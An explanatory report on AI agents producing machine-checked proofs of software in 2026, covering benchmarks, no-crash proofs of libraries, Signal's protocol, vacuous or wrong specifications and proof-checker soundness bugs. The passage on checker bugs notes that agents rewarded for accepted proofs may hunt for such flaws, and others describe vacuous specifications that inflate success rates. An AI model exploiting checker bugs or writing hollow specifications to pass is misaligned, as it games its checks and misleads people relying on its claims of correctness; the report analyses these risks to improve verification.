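VeriContest, from May 2026, is larger and harder, with 1,006 contest problems whose Verus proofs have a median length of 94 lines. GPT-5.5 had the best results, again with one try. It wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2 percent and proofs for 13.8 percent. It did all three for only 6.8 percent of the problems.

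Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues gave the specifications and code to agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and asked for proofs in Lean. The 1,007 problems in the version they used became 1,325 theorems, and the agents proved all of them. Lean accepted 71 percent of the proofs at the first official check, and no theorem needed more than seven checks. The agents could run Lean privately as often as they liked between checks and consult proofs that had already passed.

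To find out how much of the change came from the model, they also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 of them, or 36 percent, in one try and 49 within ten tries. GPT-5.5 had proved 13.8 percent of the whole set in one try and 48.5 percent of a sample with ten rounds of repair. So a newer model and more tries each made a large difference. Opus 5.5 may have seen some of the Verus proofs in training, because they had been public since May, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

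The results fit together better when the rules stand beside them.

| Test | Model | Specification | Tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, proof only | o3 | supplied | 1 | 4.9% |
| CLEVER, original rule | Opus 4.6 | its own, proved equivalent to a reference | one agent session per step, with some repeats | 37% |
| CLEVER, possible tasks | Opus 4.6 | its own, if defensible | best of two runs | 96% |
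| VeriContest, all steps | GPT-5.5 | its own, tested on examples | 1 | 6.8% |
| VeriContest, proof only | GPT-5.5 | supplied | 1 | 13.8% |
| VeriContest, 50 longest proofs | Opus 5.5 | supplied | 10 | 98% |
| VeriContest in Lean, proof only | Opus 5.5 | supplied | up to 40 official checks | 100% |

### When the model writes its own specification

Every result near 100 percent in the table comes from a test that either supplied the specification or accepted any defensible one. An unattended agent usually starts from a request in English, so a person or a tool has to write the specification first.

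Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested specification writing alone on 581 contest problems. They turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects an input and output, then ran it on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51 to 58 percent, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

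A specification can be wrong by accepting too much or too little. For example, a program might have to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A postcondition that only requires the number to be at the returned position is too weak. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it allows the position of any of the three 20s, so a verifier would accept a faulty program that returns the second or third. A precondition that each number be larger than the one before is too strong, because it excludes valid lists with repeated numbers, such as this one, and leaves them without any guarantee.

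Measured success depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the results. Agarwal and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as they added tests, and that an AI judge reading the specifications missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught. Experts also miss such errors. Xie and colleagues ran deliberately wrong outputs against VeriContest's own specifications and found 60 specifications that accepted some of the wrong outputs. One, for a problem about positions in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

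In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each task, the model wrote a specification and then a program to be verified against it. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a program that the verifier accepted for 338 tasks. Only 239 of those programs, about 60 percent of the 400 tasks, had a specification that covered every requirement on a list the researchers had drawn up. The other 99 specifications were scored as incomplete, though some may have been adequate, because the scoring gives no credit for clauses that its software cannot interpret.

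The gap was widest in C, where the verifier accepted 73 programs but only 30 had complete specifications. In Python, the figures were 79 and 76. A C specification has to describe which memory a function may read and change, as well as what it returns.

Asking for a fuller specification had limited benefit, because a more demanding specification makes a program harder to prove. When Kimi K2.7 Code followed a procedure for listing every requirement first, its Rust specifications covered 76 percent of the requirements instead of 70, but the number of programs it could verify fell from 91 to 60. Sonnet 5's overall success rose to 65.5 percent with both that procedure and repeated repair of the code. When the researchers supplied the specifications, the verifier accepted nearly 98 percent of Sonnet 5's programs.

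### What a short proof costs

The Lean proofs of the VeriContest programs cost $1,792 in total at list prices, with a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the run with a much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, attempting each theorem first. Opus 5.5 then took over the 179 that Luna could not prove. The recorded cost fell to $643, which excludes some Luna sessions whose cost was not recorded. Small models had also improved quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it attempted, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten for about 50 cents each with a moderate reasoning budget.

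The programs in VeriContest average 37 lines, so $1,792 comes to about five cents per line, compared with $362 per line for seL4. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the seL4 figure covers more than the proofs and contest problems are self-contained, while the parts of a kernel share invariants. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how much of their result applies to their customers' software, where somebody has to write each specification from scratch.

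## Proofs of compiled programs at scale in late 2026

The contest programs that agents verified in October 2026 average 37 lines, and nobody depends on them. That month and the next, three groups published machine-checked proofs about larger or more realistic programs. All three worked on compiled programs, the instructions that a processor executes. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove that selected functions in 123 open-source libraries do not crash. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 proved a property of a program for x86, the type of processor in most servers.

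### From a fuzz test to a theorem

An agent needs a specification before it can prove anything, and few libraries have one. Many have fuzz tests, however. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source projects. Each test is a short function that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. A simplified one for cJSON, a small C library that reads the data format JSON, might look like this:

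```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char *text = copy_to_string(data, size);
    cJSON *result = cJSON_Parse(text);
    cJSON_Delete(result);
    free(text);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzz test has no expected answer, because the fuzzer looks only for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the project turned such tests into proofs. The theorem covers the same function as the test, but claims that no input under 64 MiB causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). In Hoare's terms, the precondition is that the input is shorter than 64 MiB, and the postcondition is that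 the program has exited normally.

A limit of 64 MiB allows inputs of up to 67,108,864 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values. The number of inputs the theorem covers therefore has about 160 million digits. A fuzzer can try only a tiny sample of those inputs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. This avoids having models write specifications from English descriptions, the step they do worst. But the resulting specifications are weak. A version of cJSON that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy them, just as a grid of zeros satisfied Gerhart's specification for magic squares.

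Claude proved the theorem for 239 of these functions, about two per library. The project calls them entry points. The theorems do not cover code that no chosen entry point reaches. For example, if a library can read and write images but its fuzz test only reads them, the code for writing images could still crash.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of accepted Rocq proofs, an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. For cJSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 lines for each line of code. In 1977, Dijkstra called 66 lines of proof per line of program a caricature.

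### Why the proofs are about processor instructions

The libraries' authors mostly wrote in C, but the theorems are about their programs after translation into instructions for RISC-V, a processor design with a small, openly published instruction set. The absolute-value function shows the difference. A typical compiler turns the C version into three RISC-V instructions before the return:

```
sraiw  a5, a0, 31    # a5 = -1 if x is negative, otherwise 0
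xor    a0, a0, a5    # flip every bit of x if x is negative
subw   a0, a0, a5    # add 1 if x was negative
```

If x is −5, the second instruction gives 4 and the third gives 5. If x is `INT_MIN`, flipping the bits gives 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 wraps around to −2,147,483,648. The C standard leaves this case undefined, but the RISC-V manual defines what each instruction does, so a proof about the compiled function needs no precondition on x. The function doesn't crash on `INT_MIN`, but it returns a negative number. If the program uses that number as a list index, it may read memory outside the list, and the proof will fail at that point.

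Verifying compiled code also removes the compiler from the trusted base. If the compiler mistranslates a line, as every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested sometimes did, the error is in the instructions the proof has to cover. Leip (2026) adds in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the same method works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code. Nobody has to rewrite old software in a language designed for verification.

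The disadvantage is that the proofs are long. Compiled code has lost its variable names and types, and its loops have become jumps. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A self-contained compiled program also includes C standard library routines for jobs such as allocating memory, which helps explain why 391 lines of cJSON needed so much proof.

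*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a different project, in which Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, line by line in Lean. The agent tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of the code to be covered. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Copying is a good way to find bugs, but the theorems are about the copy. As with any translated program, a mistake in the copy could make a theorem false of the original.

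### When a proof stalls on a real bug

Suppose a library copies a name from its input into a 100-byte buffer. To prove that the copy is safe, Claude has to show that the name is never longer than 100 bytes. If it can't, the proof may only need a stronger invariant that records a limit set earlier in the program. But if nothing limits the length, a 101-byte name overflows the buffer, so no proof exists.

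Claude can then build an input with a 101-byte name to confirm the bug, add the missing check, and prove the theorem for the repaired program instead. The theorem applies only to the repaired version, so people benefit only once they install it.

Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

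This is strong evidence that fuzz testing misses errors, because OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries. It is weaker evidence that finding the errors required proof, because Anthropic also observes that AI can now easily find bugs in most software, and an agent that read the same code closely might have found many of these errors at lower cost. But only the proof can establish that no errors of the kind it covers remain.

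### One thread, fixed memory and an uncommon processor

The theorems describe a simpler computer than most people have, with a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and a fixed amount of memory. A web server usually runs many threads, and it can crash if one thread releases a piece of memory while another is still using it, even if each thread would be safe on its own. Separation logic can handle such programs, but these proofs do not cover them.

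They also leave out faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries when it starts. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C standard library on Linux. The project used RISC-V and a simpler library called musl. A RISC-V proof makes a crash on x86 less likely, because most crashes come from mistakes in the source code that both versions share. But the x86 version consists of different instructions, so the theorem does not apply to it.

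Zellic and V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published their first result on 30 October. Leip illustrates the extra difficulty with two compiled versions of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps and 1 return, while the version glibc selected for the team's processor has 316, including 45 jumps and 12 returns. A simple C program on x86 with glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code.

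Their proof follows a small program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including its use of memory, input and output. It shows that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before then. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine. Leip believes that it is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The result suggests that the more common processor is not an obstacle in principle, although one small program is a much smaller task than 123 libraries.

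Proofs about compiled code can show more than the absence of crashes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. A program that ignored its input would not conform. The proof was possible because a written standard already existed, as one does for compression and encryption but not for most programs.

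### A Python interpreter that Claude wrote

People wrote nearly all of the 123 libraries. The most direct evidence about machine-written code comes from a part of the project in which Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and then proved with Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. This is a much stronger property than not crashing, because the interpreter must also return the right results, such as 4 when a Python program adds 2 and 2.

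The researchers planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random tests failed to expose five of them, whereas the proof failed for all seven.

Seven bugs are too few to estimate how often random tests miss errors in general. The result for the proof hardly depends on the number of bugs, because a sound verifier cannot accept a program that violates its specification. It can catch a bug only if the specification covers the behaviour that the bug affects. The experiment did not test for mistakes in the specification, which would have produced an incorrect interpreter that still passed.

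In another test, Claude's interpreter and CPython ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs, and OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95 percent of cases. The rest, up to about 850 programs, were known edge cases. Since the proof shows that the interpreter matches its specification, these runs mainly tested whether the specification describes real Python. An error that affects one random program in ten million would still have about an 84 percent chance of going undetected in 1.7 million tests.

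Kleppmann wrote that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handcrafted code. The interpreter partly supports this, because an agent that writes the program can also choose a structure that is easy to prove correct, as seL4's designers did by hand. With the existing libraries, Claude had to prove correct what the compiler produced from other people's code.

The favourable result depends on having an older program that gives the right answers, which most new programs lack. CPython has existed for decades, so the researchers could run it to see what the right answer was. If a company asks an agent for a new billing system, it may have no older program to run to check what each bill should be.

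The no-crash theorem carries over to new code more easily, because crashing is wrong in almost any program. But OSS-Fuzz already had fuzz tests for the 123 libraries, whereas a new program has none. If the agent also writes the test, it could choose an entry point that avoids the difficult code. Somebody would have to check that the test reaches the code that receives untrusted input, which takes much less reading than reviewing the whole program.

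### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents, on 10 November 2026. According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system runs on a model called Gemini Carbon. Its target was libsignal, the library Signal uses to encrypt messages. Five people worked on the project for four weeks.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents' proofs cover a small command-line program built around libsignal, not the whole library or app. In the program, two people set up a conversation and exchange messages. The researchers compiled it for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. They excluded the code that generates keys, so the proofs do not rule out a key that an attacker could guess.

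Besides not crashing, the program must keep messages secret, confirm who sent them, and limit the damage if an attacker steals a key. Forward secrecy means that a key stolen today does not reveal yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again after the two sides have exchanged new keys.

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. Cryptographers then check whether an attacker who can intercept, replay and alter messages could still learn a secret. This can reveal that a program accepts old messages as new, but not that the encryption has a mathematical weakness. A computational proof allows the attacker to attempt any feasible calculation and assumes that particular problems are too hard to solve. DeepMind's computational proofs covered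 attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with a future quantum computer, DeepMind gave only a symbolic proof that the initial exchange of keys stays secret.

To test the system, the researchers restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In each case the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents had not tried hard enough. However, the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers chose them.

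People decided what the agents should prove, and the agents marked about 1 percent of the code for closer human review. The proofs also rely on about 26,000 lines that no proof covers, which contain the security specifications and the description of what AArch64 instructions do. At the pace Fagan recommended, a four-person inspection of these lines would take about 1,500 person-hours, while five people working 40 hours a week for four weeks have 800 person-hours in total. But the processor description needs checking only once, because later projects can reuse it.

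Reports differ on the number of lines of proof. The summary attached to the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) and Schock both give more than six million. The best figure is about 6.5 million, which EconoTimes takes from DeepMind's research paper. The three million figure is probably an earlier or narrower count. DeepMind has published the files on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), so anyone can count the lines and run Lean on the files.

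### What the proofs cost

The comparison with seL4 is striking, but the theorems differ in strength.

| | seL4 | cJSON | Signal test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | the C code does only what its specification allows | no crash on inputs under 64 MiB | secrecy and authenticity of messages |
| Proof lines | 200,000 | 630,000 | 6.5 million |
| Written by | people | Claude | AlphaProof Code |

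DeepMind's five people spent 20 person-weeks, or about 0.4 person-years. The specifications, tools and proofs for seL4 took 20.5 person-years, about fifty times as much. DeepMind's figure excludes the work of building AlphaProof Code and the cost of running it, but the difference is so large that these omissions are unlikely to reverse the comparison for a company that already has such a system.

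Proofs like those in the Anthropic and Theorem project come to about $220,000 for OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed flaw. At seL4's price of $362 per line, that would have paid for about 600 lines of C, and OpenSSL has hundreds of thousands. The two prices are not directly comparable, because seL4's higher price covered a proof of full agreement with a specification. But the cheaper theorem would have been enough to rule out Heartbleed, a memory-safety error, if one of the entry points accepted heartbeat messages.

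The proofs cost little compared with what such a flaw can cost. If 10,000 websites had each spent $400 on replacing their keys after Heartbleed, the total would have been $4 million, eighteen times the price of the proofs. But since that cost was spread over so many websites, an organization that acts for all of them, such as a foundation or a large cloud company, would have to pay for the proofs.

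Most of the cost is for computing. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. If a line of proof takes ten tokens, the finished cJSON proof contains about 6.3 million. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, writing it out once would cost about $160, and all 180 million lines would cost $45,000. The real cost is higher and hard to estimate from a proof's length, because an agent also uses tokens for failed drafts and for rereading code and error messages.

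Updates add to the cost because a theorem about a compiled program applies to one exact sequence of instructions, which even a new version of the compiler can change. If OpenSSL issues four updates a year, completely new proofs for each would cost $880,000 annually, or $88,000 if the agents can reuse nine tenths of the old work. Reuse on that scale is not certain, since one small feature in seL4 broke proofs across the whole kernel. An agent can at least start repairing proofs as soon as the code changes, whereas seL4's developers had to find available specialists.

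Theorem has also estimated what it would take to extend the proofs to the Nix package collection, which contains more than 100,000 pieces of software. The estimate assumes that the amount of proof a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate, and small changes in that rate greatly affect the result. If the average package costs a hundredth as much as OpenSSL, or $2,200, the whole collection would cost $220 million at present prices. After three years, that cost would fall to about $3.4 million if the doubling takes six months, but only to $27.5 million if it takes a year.

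The price of proofs will probably fall somewhat, since Claude Haiku 5.5 could prove contest programs that its predecessor could not. But the libraries in OSS-Fuzz came with tests that agents could turn into theorems, and many packages have no such tests. For those packages, the price of a proof would also include deciding what to prove.

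## What a checked proof of machine-written code can miss

For Signal and the 123 open-source libraries, people chose what the agents had to prove or took it from existing fuzz tests. An agent that starts from a request in English usually has to write the specification too, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof of any statement, however useless. Even a proof of the right statement holds only if the checker and the unproved code beneath the program are correct.

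### Proofs of almost nothing

A vacuous proof is one that the checker accepts although the statement proved says little or nothing about what the program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, it might look like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

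method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this function returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny accepts it because the specification, `MaxCorrect`, only requires the result to be at least zero. Without the `ensures` line, Dafny would still accept the function, but without checking its result.

Vempaty and colleagues argue that three questions are lost in a single success rate: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postconditions refer to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. For the second, they wrote a check that looks for a postcondition mentioning something defined in the specification file. It runs in less than a hundredth of a second. `Max` passes because its postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`, so the error can be found only by comparing the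 specification with what the user wanted.

They applied the check to a system that Yue Li and others published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool converts it to Python. They rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
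| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those, with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1 percent figure greatly overstates the share of programs proved correct, but it does not show that the model cheated. The prompt, which the researchers copied word for word from the original system, never asked for postconditions, and its example showed a method without any, followed by a list of expected outputs. Dafny assumes such expectations during verification and tests them only when the program runs. The model's output followed this example. Most of the programs also worked, since 92.6 percent of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests.

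A proof can be untied without being empty. For example, the postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies a method that doubles a number, but it would fail the check because it mentions nothing from a separate file.

The researchers' system, VCG, rejects any component without a tied postcondition. On two collections of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) still failed hidden tests. Likely causes include weak specifications like `MaxCorrect`, mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and mistakes in the tests, but the totals do not separate these causes.

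In the second collection, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests. A further check found that only 535 of them (41 percent) also had an adequate specification, meaning that the precondition matched the intended one and the postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The other 781 programs appeared correct, but their proofs did not establish that they were.

A proof can also be vacuous because its assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3ˣ is never 5, and the translated claim is true because its condition never holds. In the same way, if no input can meet a contract's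 precondition, every program satisfies the contract.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A detailed specification can still be wrong. Some mistakes make a proof impossible. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody can prove it.

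Other mistakes make the proof easier. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by requiring the sum of the primes minus the even number to be 0, instead of requiring the two to be equal. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 appear to work for every even number from 6 up. Six proof checkers accepted the result. A billing program's specification could contain the same mistake. If it subtracts payments from charges in natural numbers, a customer who has overpaid owes 0, and the proof will succeed even though the program loses the customer's credit.

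Sometimes a checked proof establishes a true theorem, but not the one advertised. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean file proves a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the Lean code proved more than it did, so a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would be responsible for the mistake.

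These errors are hardest to notice when the same agent writes the specification and the code. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over $100, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100. It writes `total >= 100` in both, and the proof succeeds. If somebody else had written `total > 100` in the specification, the proof would have failed at exactly $100 and exposed the disagreement. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this point in 1979, insisting that program and specification must have independent origins.

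Agents also misdescribe existing code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd, so a proof about it would not have shown that etcd's code was correct. In the same project, leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for valid syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

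### Runtime Verification's argument

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for customers. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of Anthropic's code libraries, which produced 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and think this is an excellent way to find more. But they argue that it does not establish that the code is correct, because nobody has checked the formal model or the specification.

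More generally, they claim that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. Before a prover can start on a queue that several threads share, somebody has to choose whether to prove that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled thread cannot block the others. They also have to decide what to assume, such as whether a request for memory can fail.

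A company that sells specification work has an interest in this conclusion, but results from other groups support it. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every VeriContest theorem when given the specification, but Agarwal and colleagues found that leading models often failed to write correct specifications themselves. The audit of CLEVER's reference specifications suggests that experts also have trouble writing them correctly.

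### The overflow under lean-zip

The compression program lean-zip shows how an error can get in even when the proof is valid and its statement is reasonable. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture slides, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the C library zlib in Lean, passed its test suite and proved the new code correct. The main theorem is a round trip. For any data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level,

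decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Proving that lean-zip recovers the original data when it decompresses its own files is useful, since losing data is the worst thing a compression program can do. But this property is not enough on its own, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only files that lean-zip produced, while an attacker can send the decompressor any file.

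*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes using Claude to attack lean-zip over a weekend in 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up early if it knew about the proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand based on known weaknesses in zlib. It found two bugs.

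The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit number can be at most 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n has that value, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program then read as much of the file as there was into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this by giving the largest possible number as the size of its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so any Lean program that let an outsider choose such a size.

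The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. It used whatever size the file listed, so a tiny file with a listed size of exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Both attacks, like Heartbleed, rely on a length that the sender supplies and the program doesn't check.

Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The blog compares this to the tests of CompCert, which also found no bugs in the proved stages, only in the code around them. However, Lean prevents most memory errors even without a round-trip proof, and Claude credited Lean's type system for the result. The attack is therefore better evidence for the value of writing such programs in Lean than for the value of proving the theorem.

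A proof about the compiled program, like those for the 123 libraries, would have had to deal with the faulty addition even without a better theorem about compression, because the compiled program includes the runtime's instructions.

### When the proof checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof was invalid and relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. For one complicated kind of data definition, Lean's kernel discarded some parts before checking them. nanoda checked those parts but failed to check a name inside another kind of expression. The proof put such an expression in a part that Lean's kernel discarded,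 so both checkers missed the error.

A bug that lets a proof checker accept a contradiction undermines every theorem, because any statement can then be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready for one such bug an hour after they received a short version of the exploit. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), warned that the bug could be exploited even through comparator, the tool they recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

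It was one of several that summer. Six days earlier, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which Lean showed its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

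Mathematicians trying to prove a true theorem rarely run into bugs that let a proof checker accept an invalid proof, but an agent rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof may look for them. De Moura's slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning "is just so good at finding these backdoors".

One defence is to run several checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that this works. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would prefer to make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data definitions, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle derives such definitions from a few basic axioms, using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false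 theorem.

Paulson makes a strong case for small kernels, but he gives separate checkers too little credit. De Moura reported two days later that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to publish a false theorem, so they do not quite answer Paulson's challenge, but they do show that an attacker who has one bug usually needs a second. The checkers must be truly separate, though. Lean4Lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is trying to prove correct, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had copied that part of its design.

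In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) has since announced four additional kernels, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem shows that this kernel cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is itself consistent. Errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip overflow was, remain a risk, so Breitner also used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. To get past both versions, a false proof would probably have to exploit matching bugs in two unrelated compilers.

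After these repairs, a flaw in the checker is probably the smallest danger for someone who runs all the kernels. Dafny users have less protection, and Lean's developers, who offer a rival tool, call Dafny's trusted base "vast" in their slides. Running the kernels can be difficult, though. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could not compile it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of using outside checkers will not work for the billion-line libraries people are now proposing.

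### Why a bug report is easier to judge

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares what a person has to do to believe a bug report and to believe a claim of verification. A bug report states that one failure exists and includes an input that produces it. A claim of verification covers every input, and a single mistake in a definition, the model of the machine or the checker can invalidate it.

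lean-zip is a good example of the difference. To confirm the overflow, anyone could run a five-line program. To confirm that lean-zip is "verified", a person has to read the round-trip theorem and the definitions behind it, notice that no theorem covers the archive reader, and then decide whether to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification and does not suggest replacing it with bug reports, which cannot show that no bugs are left. He wants people to name the property they proved and what they trusted, instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic and Google DeepMind did this when they announced their proofs about the 123 libraries and Signal.

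Keles also argues that reputation used to help readers trust a proof. When a team had spent years on seL4 or CompCert, readers could assume that it had not proved something trivial. Other researchers also reviewed the work, built on it and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Whatever the exact figure, the number of people able to judge such claims has certainly not grown at that rate, and an agent has no career to lose by proving something trivial.

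### Ways to check a specification

The simplest remedy is a specification short enough for people to read. De Moura expects AI to write the proofs and draft many specifications, but he calls the formal statement the "trust anchor" and leaves it to a person to confirm that it matches what they meant. One of his examples is Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. One theorem about Cedar states that a request is denied if any rule forbids it, which a manager with no training in logic could approve.

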